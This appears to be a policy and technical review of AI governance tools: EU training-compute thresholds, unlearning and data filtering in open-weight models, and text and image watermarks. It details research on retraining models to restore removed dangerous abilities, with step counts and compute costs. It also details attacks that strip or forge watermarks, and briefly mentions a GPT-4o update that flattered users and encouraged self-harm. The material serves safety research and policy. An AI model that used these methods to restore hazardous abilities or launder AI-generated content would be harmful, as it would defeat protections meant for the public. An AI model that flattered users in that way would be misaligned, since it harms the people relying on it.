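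DeepSeek-R1 shows that a capable model can fall below the EU's compute threshold. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. Yet by Raschka's measure, R1 was only about four months behind closed models when it came out in January 2025.

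Developers have also changed how they use compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were getting less benefit from ever larger pre-training runs, though it argues that the race to build bigger models isn't over. Reasoning models get some of their ability from working longer on each answer, and none of the thresholds counts that compute. For example, a larger token allowance let GPT-5.3 Codex complete much longer hacking tasks without adding to its training compute.

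Fine-tuning also tends to fall below compute thresholds. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals, or restoring knowledge that its developer filtered out, takes a tiny fraction of that. Legal obligations would probably not deter someone intent on doing this, but the rule also exempts companies that openly sell models modified this way.

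Ansari found that no government can independently check the compute figures that developers report, or tell whether a developer has split a run across several providers. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to become widely used. If a law needed such chips by 2032, development would have to start now.

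### How the US kept raising its limit on supercomputer exports

American export rules had the same problem in the 1990s. They classified computers by millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell certain countries any computer above a set limit. The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia.

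| Date of the rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold over the six years, an average of about 1.7-fold a year. It less than doubled in the first three and a half years, then rose fifteenfold in the next two and a half. By 1999 ordinary computers were catching up with the limit, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer that the government restricted.

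Congress had added to the delay. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising that threshold. Chips could improve noticeably in that time. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in 2000.

The limit also stopped working as intended, because buyers could link many permitted computers together to match a forbidden one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective for this reason. Raising the limit couldn't solve that problem, and lowering it would have restricted office computers. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance, and it has since had to raise the new limit several times.

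Export controls had one advantage over the EU's threshold. Computer makers lost sales whenever the limit was too low, so they pressed the government to raise it. Companies also have reason to complain about an AI threshold that covers too many models, but none of them loses sales when it covers too few.

### The EU's unfinished revision

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The European Commission planned to brief member states on September 18, 2025.

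In October 2025 the European Commission's research arm published six studies, including one on training-compute thresholds (MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025)). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal document from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The document gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need to designate capable models below the threshold.

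In April the European Commission still hadn't committed to changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which tens of models were about to pass (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Legislators could then have changed it themselves in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27. The package amended Articles 50 and 56 but not the articles on systemic risk between them.

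On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, with the old threshold still in place. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the November 18 meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. The summary mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold. Fourteen months after the planned briefing, the threshold was still 10^25. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act in December 2026, the period for objections could keep it from taking effect until March or June 2027.

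Some researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, with periodic review. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. It would also remove the tenfold margin that lets the current threshold cover somewhat more efficient models. The Commission's hesitation may therefore be less harmful than it seems, provided its staff can handle the extra models.

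### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the most sustained case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a finished model by giving it better data, tools or more time to answer. No one had shown that risk rises sharply at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker recommends that they adjust them as models change and combine them with other measures of risk.

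Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept many of these points in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but think the thresholds are useful. They would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then base a developer's obligations on the model's abilities and how people use it. Kumar and Manning take the same view, since compute tracks ability reasonably well and is easier to measure than anything else available at that stage.

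The disagreement is about which mistakes the filter makes. If it catches a harmless model, the closer look will correct the error, which takes some time and money. A dangerous model that it misses never gets a closer look, and Hooker's examples of small models that outperform large ones all illustrate this second mistake. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore convincing for a low threshold with light initial duties, but much weaker for a high threshold that exempts everything below it.

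### What could replace a fixed number

One option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Regulators might like this because the median forecast for the number of models covered stays fairly steady. If the rule covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest, that forecast is 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, although the intervals run from 6 to 35 (last column of the forecast table).

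But models that drop out of the rule's coverage do not become less dangerous. Kumar and Manning estimate that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a new model the size of today's largest would be exempt in about 18 months. The rule is therefore suited to regulating frontier models, but not to regulating all models above a fixed level of capability.

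A single large training run can also raise the threshold abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. By its estimates, new models trained with as much compute as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then have been exempt. Smaller developers might not know the current threshold, since companies often keep their training compute secret. A regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce a new threshold every few months.

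Capability tests measure something closer to what legislators care about than training compute does. They would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-R1 and exempt a large but harmless one. But they happen only after the developer has paid to train the model and may already be using it internally. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, so a developer who wants to stay exempt has a reason to test less thoroughly. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and without an inexpensive way to screen them, either every developer pays for testing or the regulator has to guess.

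Agreed methods are also missing. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). For now, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice.

On paper, the EU already has the third option, designation with rebuttal. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has high-impact capabilities, and can argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert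 from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Together, the two procedures could correct both kinds of mistake, but designation works less well than the rebuttal. Developers have a strong incentive to use the rebuttal, while designation depends on officials noticing a model whose developer may never have contacted them. The panel had first met only shortly before enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement, names no model designated for its capabilities. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so any designation would be easy to confirm.

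One legal objection to designation is that it is unpredictable. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category instead of settling what it means. A company near the frontier can tolerate this uncertainty, but a start-up that has trained a surprisingly good small model may not know whether it belongs to the most heavily regulated group in the industry. A FLOP count was supposed to prevent this problem.

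Rules for companies avoid some of these difficulties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing duties on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. A company's security and internal use of AI affect all its models. Splitting one training run into several doesn't let a company escape the rules, and spending is easier to audit than FLOP.

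Rules that apply only to large companies miss small companies that distil a dangerous model cheaply and foreign developers whose weights anyone can download. Revenue is a particularly awkward test because a start-up can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. California applies its revenue test only to companies that have exceeded 10^26 operations, so the test shortens the list of covered companies but doesn't replace the compute threshold.

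The EU can partly address models below the systemic-risk threshold without a new law. Its guidelines treat most generative models above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose models, whose developers must document how they built them. The Commission could search this much larger group for models to designate as posing systemic risk. But the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission would therefore have the least information about small open-weight models, which it can't recall if it discovers a danger after their release.

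## Unlearning and data filtering in open-weight models

Developers who release a model's weights have two main ways to keep a dangerous ability out of them. Unlearning removes the ability after training, and data filtering stops the model from learning it. Both rely on the assumption that teaching the model the missing ability costs more than an attacker can spend.

### How the two methods work

Most unlearning methods start with a "forget set" of unwanted text and a "retain set" of everything else. Further training makes the model less likely to produce text from the forget set while preserving its behaviour on the retain set. RMU, the method researchers most often compare against, pushes the model's internal representation of forbidden topics towards a random direction.

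Unlearning changes what a model produces now but not how easily it can learn. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, applied four unlearning methods to a model that had never seen certain facts about 20 fictional authors. They then trained each version on other facts about the same authors, and all four learned a good deal. The version treated with RMU, one of the four methods, rose from 0.032 to 0.257 on a measure of how much of the text the model could reproduce. They propose a method that also weakens the pathways through which a model would learn the forbidden subject, and report that it resists retraining better than ordinary unlearning.

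Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces these side effects, but fine-tuning still weakens the unlearning. A company that hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune it can reapply the same unlearning update with little compute after each customer's training, but nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy do so.

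Filtering has to happen before training, which gives it a long lead time. A developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a training run, and would then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much further training a released model can undergo before a missing ability returns. Researchers choose some training text and a target score, then count the steps or tokens the model needs to reach that score. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a batch of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, each batch held 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps came to about 300 million tokens.

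The target score matters as much as the count. Many studies use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test with four options per question, as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on average, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. *Deep Ignorance* therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions.

A successful attack shows that defeating the safeguard takes no more resources than the testers used. As with jailbreaks, a failed attack provides little evidence about methods the testers didn't try.

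### Early methods lasted dozens of steps

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested nine earlier defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted the training steps each defended model needed to score above 60% on the WMDP-Bio benchmark. At the fastest training setting, the defended models needed between 20 and 66 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended model.

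At the gentlest setting, seven of the nine were still below 60% after 510 steps, and one of them, TAR, had barely improved. A developer who tested only that setting would have thought TAR very durable, even though an attacker could have beaten it in 66 steps by trying a few others.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested defences designed to resist fine-tuning against two kinds of attack that require none. The attacks succeeded 16% to 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% when the safeguard faced no attack. The knowledge was still in the models, so a count of training steps would have greatly overstated the effort needed to attack them.

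### What Deep Ignorance tested

If the knowledge survives unlearning, developers can instead filter it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models of the same design from scratch with different filters, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. A computer-generated list of key terms flagged suspicious documents. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a weaker version kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

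The filtered models resisted further training on scientific text about the missing subjects for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after initial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, the main rival method, but the filtered models kept their protection.

In the paper's tests, a filtered model could still answer questions about a dangerous subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. These results come from small models that had no chat training and were tested only on quiz questions.

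Data filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since the two share so much knowledge.

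The University of Oxford's announcement was less cautious. It quoted Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments supported a much narrower claim, covering only 10,000 steps of one type of training.

### February 2026: slowing down the training itself

In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues tested the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. At the fastest setting, it reached 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 126 steps, roughly twice as many as the best of the nine other defences lasted but far fewer than 10,000. The two results are hard to compare because the *Deep Ignorance* paper used a harder version of WMDP-Bio and a different training setting. At a slightly gentler setting in the February tests, the filtered model hadn't reached 60% after 510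 steps.

The paper also proposes a defence, SpecDef, aimed at making training itself slow. The more sharply a model's error curves as its weights change, the smaller each training step must be. If *L* is the maximum curvature, the standard guarantee for the best simple training algorithms requires a number of steps proportional to √*L*. SpecDef makes *L* enormous without changing the model's outputs, so steps of normal size break the model and steps small enough to be safe teach it almost nothing.

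SpecDef worked against attackers who didn't know about it. But the SpecDef paper also proves that an informed attacker can undo this whole class of defences by enlarging the model, using resources that grow only in proportion to the added size. In a small test model, undoing a defence of strength 100,000 took about four times as many weights, and undoing one a hundred times stronger took ten times as many. A defender therefore gains very little by increasing the defence's strength, unlike a cryptographer who lengthens a key.

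SpecDef also blocks training on every subject, so a hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records would have the same trouble as an attacker. The defence therefore removes one of the main reasons to release weights.

### October 2026: the filtered model's advantage shrinks

The most serious challenge to *Deep Ignorance* came in October from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). They trained the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on quiz questions. Before training, they made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its outputs intact. The table gives the average of three runs.

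| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on 100 new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change erased the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and cut the gap on new ones from about 15 points to 6. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous text. How fast a model learns therefore depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it knows.

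Removing all information about the answer from a model's output doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow, as a toy example from the paper shows. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a number *a*, and the right answer is always the input itself, either 1 or −1. If *a* is zero, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. Yet a single training step can set *a* to 1, after which the model is right every time.

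Rosati and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their claim that the reported tamper resistance is an artifact of how the weights were arranged. It used only 293 training steps on 1,172 quiz questions, far less than the 300 million tokens of scientific text in the original test. The matching scores on the training questions could largely reflect memorisation. On 100 new questions, the filtered model was still six points behind, a difference of only six questions. The mathematics behind the change to the weights is also exact only for the simplest training algorithm. Elsewhere, the paper limits its conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

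The *Deep Ignorance* team does not appear to have published a reply. The natural next experiment is to repeat the original 10,000-step attack on the altered model. Until somebody does, planners should treat 10,000 steps as the result of one attack, not as a minimum for every attack.

### November 2026: one promising method and one broad failure

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

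| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that matter are much bigger. But all these figures are far below 300 million tokens, partly because the target is easier to reach, since an unfiltered model of this size doesn't know much medicine either.

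Unlearning again performed poorly in a study from the AI company Reflection. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether any method could remove an ability, withstand attacks that try to restore it, and leave related skills intact. They used harmless abilities, such as knowledge of geography and the programming language Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

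One pair of models refused all 159 test questions about geography. When a weaker model supplied a list of possible answers that included the right one, they still picked it about 91% of the time. That figure overstates how useful they would be to an attacker, because over all 159 questions they were no more accurate than the weaker model's most common answer.

Removing one skill without damaging others was also difficult. When Proud and Fram edited every layer of a model, its success rate on Perl problems fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, but such broad edits often damaged its ability in Bash, another programming language. Editing a single layer removed the skill without this damage in all five attempts, but each of the five models recovered at least half of its lost ability after training on eight examples.

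The study also found that rounding a model's weights can erase small changes to them. Models often train at high numerical precision, and companies then round the weights before releasing them. In two early runs, the loss of Perl knowledge looked 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version still in training. A developer should therefore test the exact file it plans to publish.

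### The compute cost of retraining

At six operations per weight per token, the *Deep Ignorance* attack needs about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would finish the attack in just under nine hours. The team's actual attacks took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs) because training rarely runs that efficiently.

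The next table applies the same formula to some other cases. Real runs might take around four times as long.

| Attack | Tokens | Time on one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DETER*'s largest model, filtering alone | 100,000 | 1.5 seconds |
| *DETER*'s largest model, with suppression | 2.09 million | 32 seconds |
| *Deep Ignorance* model | 300 million | 8.6 hours |
| A model that uses 37 billion weights per token, like DeepSeek-V3 | 300 million | 46 hours |
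| *Deep Ignorance* model, with a hundred times the text | 30 billion | 36 days |

The *Deep Ignorance* attack takes 34 GPU-hours, which fits RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur if a GPU rents for less than about $29 an hour. The attack on a DeepSeek-sized model might take 180 GPU-hours and would need several GPUs at once to hold the model, but it fits a lone professional's $10,000 budget at any price below about $55 an hour. Compute was never the real barrier to these attacks, and *Deep Ignorance* reaches much the same conclusion, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more for very little money.

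A forecast based on chip prices would therefore be misleading, because it would give an expiry date for a barrier that didn't exist at release.

### Whether data and expertise are the real barriers

Data is a more plausible obstacle. The 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack came from two passes through 24,453 documents, so the attack used only about 150 million different tokens. An attacker who could afford to train on 30 billion tokens would have to repeat that collection 200 times or find much more text, which cheaper compute doesn't help with.

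Making the WMDP quizzes and documents cost more than $200,000. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help. On RAND's scale, those requirements would stop amateurs and lone professionals but not a criminal group with $1 million. Truly dangerous material may be harder to gather than the published science in these tests. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

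The data barrier would disappear as soon as somebody published a suitable dataset, so the hazard rate for sudden breaks describes it better than a steady yearly decline does.

Expertise has two parts, programming and knowing whether the retrained model's answers are right. The programming is quickly getting easier because coding agents can do much of it, as the Evo 2 test suggested. A multiple-choice quiz can't measure how much a novice would struggle to judge the answers. That difficulty may be the most durable barrier, though a more capable model could help with it too.

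Most misusers won't need to carry out the attack themselves, because one skilled person can retrain a model and upload the result for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable person willing to share a modified model, which may be far larger than a typical misuser's.

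### The case for releasing weights

Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it cheaply and study it without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues add that open weights spread power more widely, and that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien expects outside safety researchers to benefit from studying open models, and from using them for AI labour if access to hosted models becomes scarce.

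The dispute over *Deep Ignorance* is a good argument for openness. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the result only because the *Deep Ignorance* models were public. Several companies say they filter their training data, but when the paper came out, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked, so outsiders couldn't check their claims.

Most models also have no dangerous ability worth removing. Even when one does, withholding the model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download. It would deprive legitimate users of the model without stopping malicious ones.

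### Release decisions

Since no existing method reliably keeps an ability out of released weights, developers need to know how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. They can test this before release by fine-tuning the model, supplying it with documents, and trying every inexpensive attack that researchers have published. How long the safeguard lasts hardly matters if the model gives an attacker little help without it, but if the model gives a lot of help, the decision to release depends entirely on a safeguard that may last only minutes.

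The testing budget should allow for falling costs. The earlier estimates for hardware and fine-tuning methods imply that the cost of compute for an attack falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4.2 each year. A model that must resist an attacker with $10,000 to spend on compute for two years would have to withstand roughly $78,000 to $176,000 of attack compute at today's prices. Testers also need realistic data, because if they train only on quiz questions, they will miss what a better-prepared attacker could do.

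Staged release gives a developer time to learn from mistakes. The developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

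Delaying a release protects the public only if nobody else releases an equally capable model in the meantime. A six-month delay by the developer of the best open-weight model could postpone everyone's access to a dangerous ability, but the same delay by a developer in third place would probably have no effect. Open models trail hosted ones by only about two to seven months, so even the leader's delay is unlikely to protect the public for long.

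For the most dangerous abilities, a developer can commit to withholding a model's weights if the model exceeds a set level of ability when tested without safeguards. Proud and Fram believe that open-weight models haven't yet reached the point where removing abilities is critical. If they're right, this is a good time to set the level, before a company has a finished model it badly wants to release. The commitment would still bind only the companies that make it. Defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work regardless of which model an attacker has downloaded.

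## Watermarks and provenance records

Data filtering and unlearning are meant to keep a model from producing harmful content. Watermarks and provenance records let the model produce the content but help people recognise it later. A watermark is part of the content, while a provenance record is attached to the file. Both last only as long as people who want to deceive others lack the skill, tools or patience to remove them.

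### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several suitable next words to choose from. One common kind of watermark, described by the United Nations University, uses a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" and makes the model slightly more likely to choose those words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green-list words.

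Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 will be favoured words by luck, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the detector finds 130, the number of standard deviations above chance is

*z* = (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Only about one unmarked passage in 75,000 would reach a *z*-score of 4.2. If someone rewrites the watermarked passage and the share of favoured words drops from 65% to 55%, *z* falls to 1.4, which about 9% of unmarked passages would reach. The remaining pattern can still be detected in a longer text. For a share *s* of favoured words in a text of *n* words, *z* = 2(*s* − 0.5)√*n*, so at a 55% share the detector needs about 1,800 words to reach 4.2 again.

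A watermark therefore usually weakens gradually, and a long report may stay detectable after edits that would hide the mark in a single paragraph. How much editing it takes to hide the mark depends on the design. With one fixed green list, a person would have to replace two thirds of the words at random to bring the share of green words down to 55%. Many designs pick a new list for each word based on the word before it, so each replacement also spoils the evidence from the next word, and replacing about 42% is enough. A leaked key would break the watermark suddenly, and a hazard rate describes that kind of failure better.

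Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, the system Google DeepMind published in 2024. Unlike a green list, this method doesn't favour any word overall. The key and the preceding words replace the random number that would normally settle the choice between suitable words, and the detector checks whether the choices match the key. As with a green list, longer passages give stronger evidence. The watermark is harder to detect in code, factual statements or a proofread essay, where Claude makes few free choices, and a complete rewrite removes it.

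### Image watermarks

Image watermarks usually hide a message of perhaps 100 bits in changes too small to see. Some systems add the message to a finished image, while others build it into the random noise from which an image generator starts. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) places SynthID-Image, Google DeepMind's image watermark, in the first group.

Researchers measure the damage to a watermark by its bit accuracy, the share of the message's bits that the detector recovers correctly. Guessing gives 50% on average. If the detector knows which message to expect, the same arithmetic applies as for text. With 100 independent bits, 92 correct bits give a *z* of 8.4, and 53 give 0.6.

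Reading an unknown message from a watermark is harder than confirming that a known one is present. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) notes that the error correction in many systems fails once bit accuracy drops below about 90% to 92%. An image can therefore lose the information about who made it long before its watermark becomes undetectable.

Marking can fail in three ways. Someone can remove a mark so that AI content passes as genuine, forge one so that content appears to come from a source that didn't make it, or use a generator that never marks its output.

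### Removing a mark

Bulychev and colleagues tested a very simple attack, adding a second watermark on top of the first. They tried six attacking watermarks against eight target watermarks on two sets of images. Five of the eight targets became almost undetectable under at least one attack, with much less visible damage to the images than the strongest earlier attacks caused. Two others, RoSteALS and ZoDiac, remained detectable at least half the time under every attack.

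The team also trained a classifier that identified an image's watermark 88% to 95% of the time, so an attacker doesn't need to know beforehand which one it carries. Together, the two steps lowered bit accuracy by 25% to 48%. A 25% drop would make the message unreadable, but a 100-bit mark with 75 correct bits still gives a *z* of 5, so a detector looking for a known message could find it.

Cao and colleagues' MarkNull attack takes more skill to build but does more damage. It uses a public image model to rebuild a picture with slight differences, without access to the detector or knowledge of how the watermark works. Across nine watermarks, it cut average bit accuracy to 53.14%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it succeeded every time against SynthID-Image. The faster of its two versions takes half a second per image and needs about 6 GB of memory, which many gaming graphics cards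 have.

UnMarker, a general-purpose attack from 2025, took more than 600 seconds per image. Some attacks from 2024 were as fast as MarkNull, but they worked only against certain watermarks, so the large speedup is in removing watermarks of unknown type. If a graphics processor rents for $1 an hour, cleaning a million images with MarkNull would cost about $140. That figure is well within RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur, but it excludes the skilled time needed to build the tool.

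### Traces that removal leaves behind

Removing an image's watermark may leave traces that software can detect. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six removal attacks, using images processed by that attack and ordinary images. With the threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed images.

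They then ran 150 marked images through each of five attacks. An attack counted as a success only if its output lost the watermark, stayed close to the original and got past the detector. One of the 750 outputs met all three conditions. Some of the attacks were poor at removing this watermark, but UnMarker removed it from all 150 images while keeping them acceptably close to the originals, and the detector still flagged every one.

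Cao and colleagues write that UnMarker fails against watermarks built into the starting noise. But in one of Goonatilake and Ateniese's tests, UnMarker removed a watermark of that type from all 186 images. One team's failure to remove a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the watermark is safe.

The forensic result also has limits. Each detector had trained on thousands of examples of the attack it was looking for, and MarkNull was not among the six attacks. Saving an image again as a JPEG, as websites often do, cut the detection rate for UnMarker to 70%. A platform that screened every image would also get far more false alarms than correct detections. If one image in 1,000 had been through a remover, a detector with these rates would flag 99 processed images and about 1,000 unprocessed ones in every 100,000. The detector would be much more useful to an investigator who already has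 a reason to suspect a particular picture.

Attackers can adapt too. Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted one attack's outputs to fool the existing detector, and 99.97% got past it, but a newly trained detector separated them perfectly from clean images. They also show that, under idealised assumptions, a watermark remover could leave no trace. Nobody has built such a remover, but better image models would presumably make that easier.

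### What the 2023 impossibility result proves

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can judge whether a changed image is still good and can make small random changes that often keep it good. The attacker makes many such changes and rejects the bad ones, which produces a random walk through the set of good images. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked images, so marked images must be a small fraction of that set. The proof assumes that the walk can reach most of the set in a reasonable number of steps, so a long enough walk will almost certainly end at an unmarked image.

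The theorem doesn't specify the cost of removal, so it would count a watermark as breakable even if removing it cost $10,000 per image. Such a watermark would still be very useful. The theorem also requires only that the final image be good, not that it show the same picture as the original. Goonatilake and Ateniese tried a version of the attack with 50 rounds of edits per image. It removed the mark from all 123 images in one test, but in a separate sample only 47 of 100 stayed close enough to the original. That could be acceptable to someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood, but perhaps not to someone who needs to keep a particular face or document intact.

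Public image models can already make small edits and score the results, so both abilities are getting cheaper. The theorem therefore gives planners reason to expect removal costs to keep falling, but it doesn't show how fast.

### Forged marks and unmarked generators

A watermark that survives every edit is still unreliable if anyone can copy it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats resistance to forgery as separate from resistance to removal, because an attacker may be able to copy a valid pattern from a genuine image onto a harmful one. A company accused of making that image would then have to show that its own detector was wrong.

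Re-watermarking can also enable forgery. In most of the combinations that Bulychev and colleagues tested, the detector recovered the second message perfectly, so the last person to mark an image could plausibly claim to own it. However, the attacker used a freely available watermark and chose the message, which is easier than counterfeiting a particular company's secret mark.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude's mark can appear on ideas and text that came from a person, because people use Claude to proofread, translate and convert files. An opponent could therefore deceive people without forging anything, by presenting a marked translation of a genuine document as proof that AI had invented it.

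Improving a watermark doesn't affect images from generators that don't use one. Anyone who runs an open-weight image model can usually leave the watermark out, and the attack then costs only as much as running the model. The table lists what each route requires.

| Way around the mark | Resource needed | Is it getting cheaper? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting marked text | A person's time or another language model | Yes, along with the price of inference |
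| Re-watermarking an image | A freely available watermarking tool | It is already almost free |
| MarkNull | A graphics card, a public image model and skilled time to build the tool | Yes; the skilled time drops out once somebody shares a working tool |
| Forging a company's secret mark | Its key, or enough marked samples to copy the pattern | Samples are becoming plentiful, but stealing a key depends on the company's security |
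| Using an unmarked generator | An open-weight model and a computer to run it | Yes, as smaller models improve |

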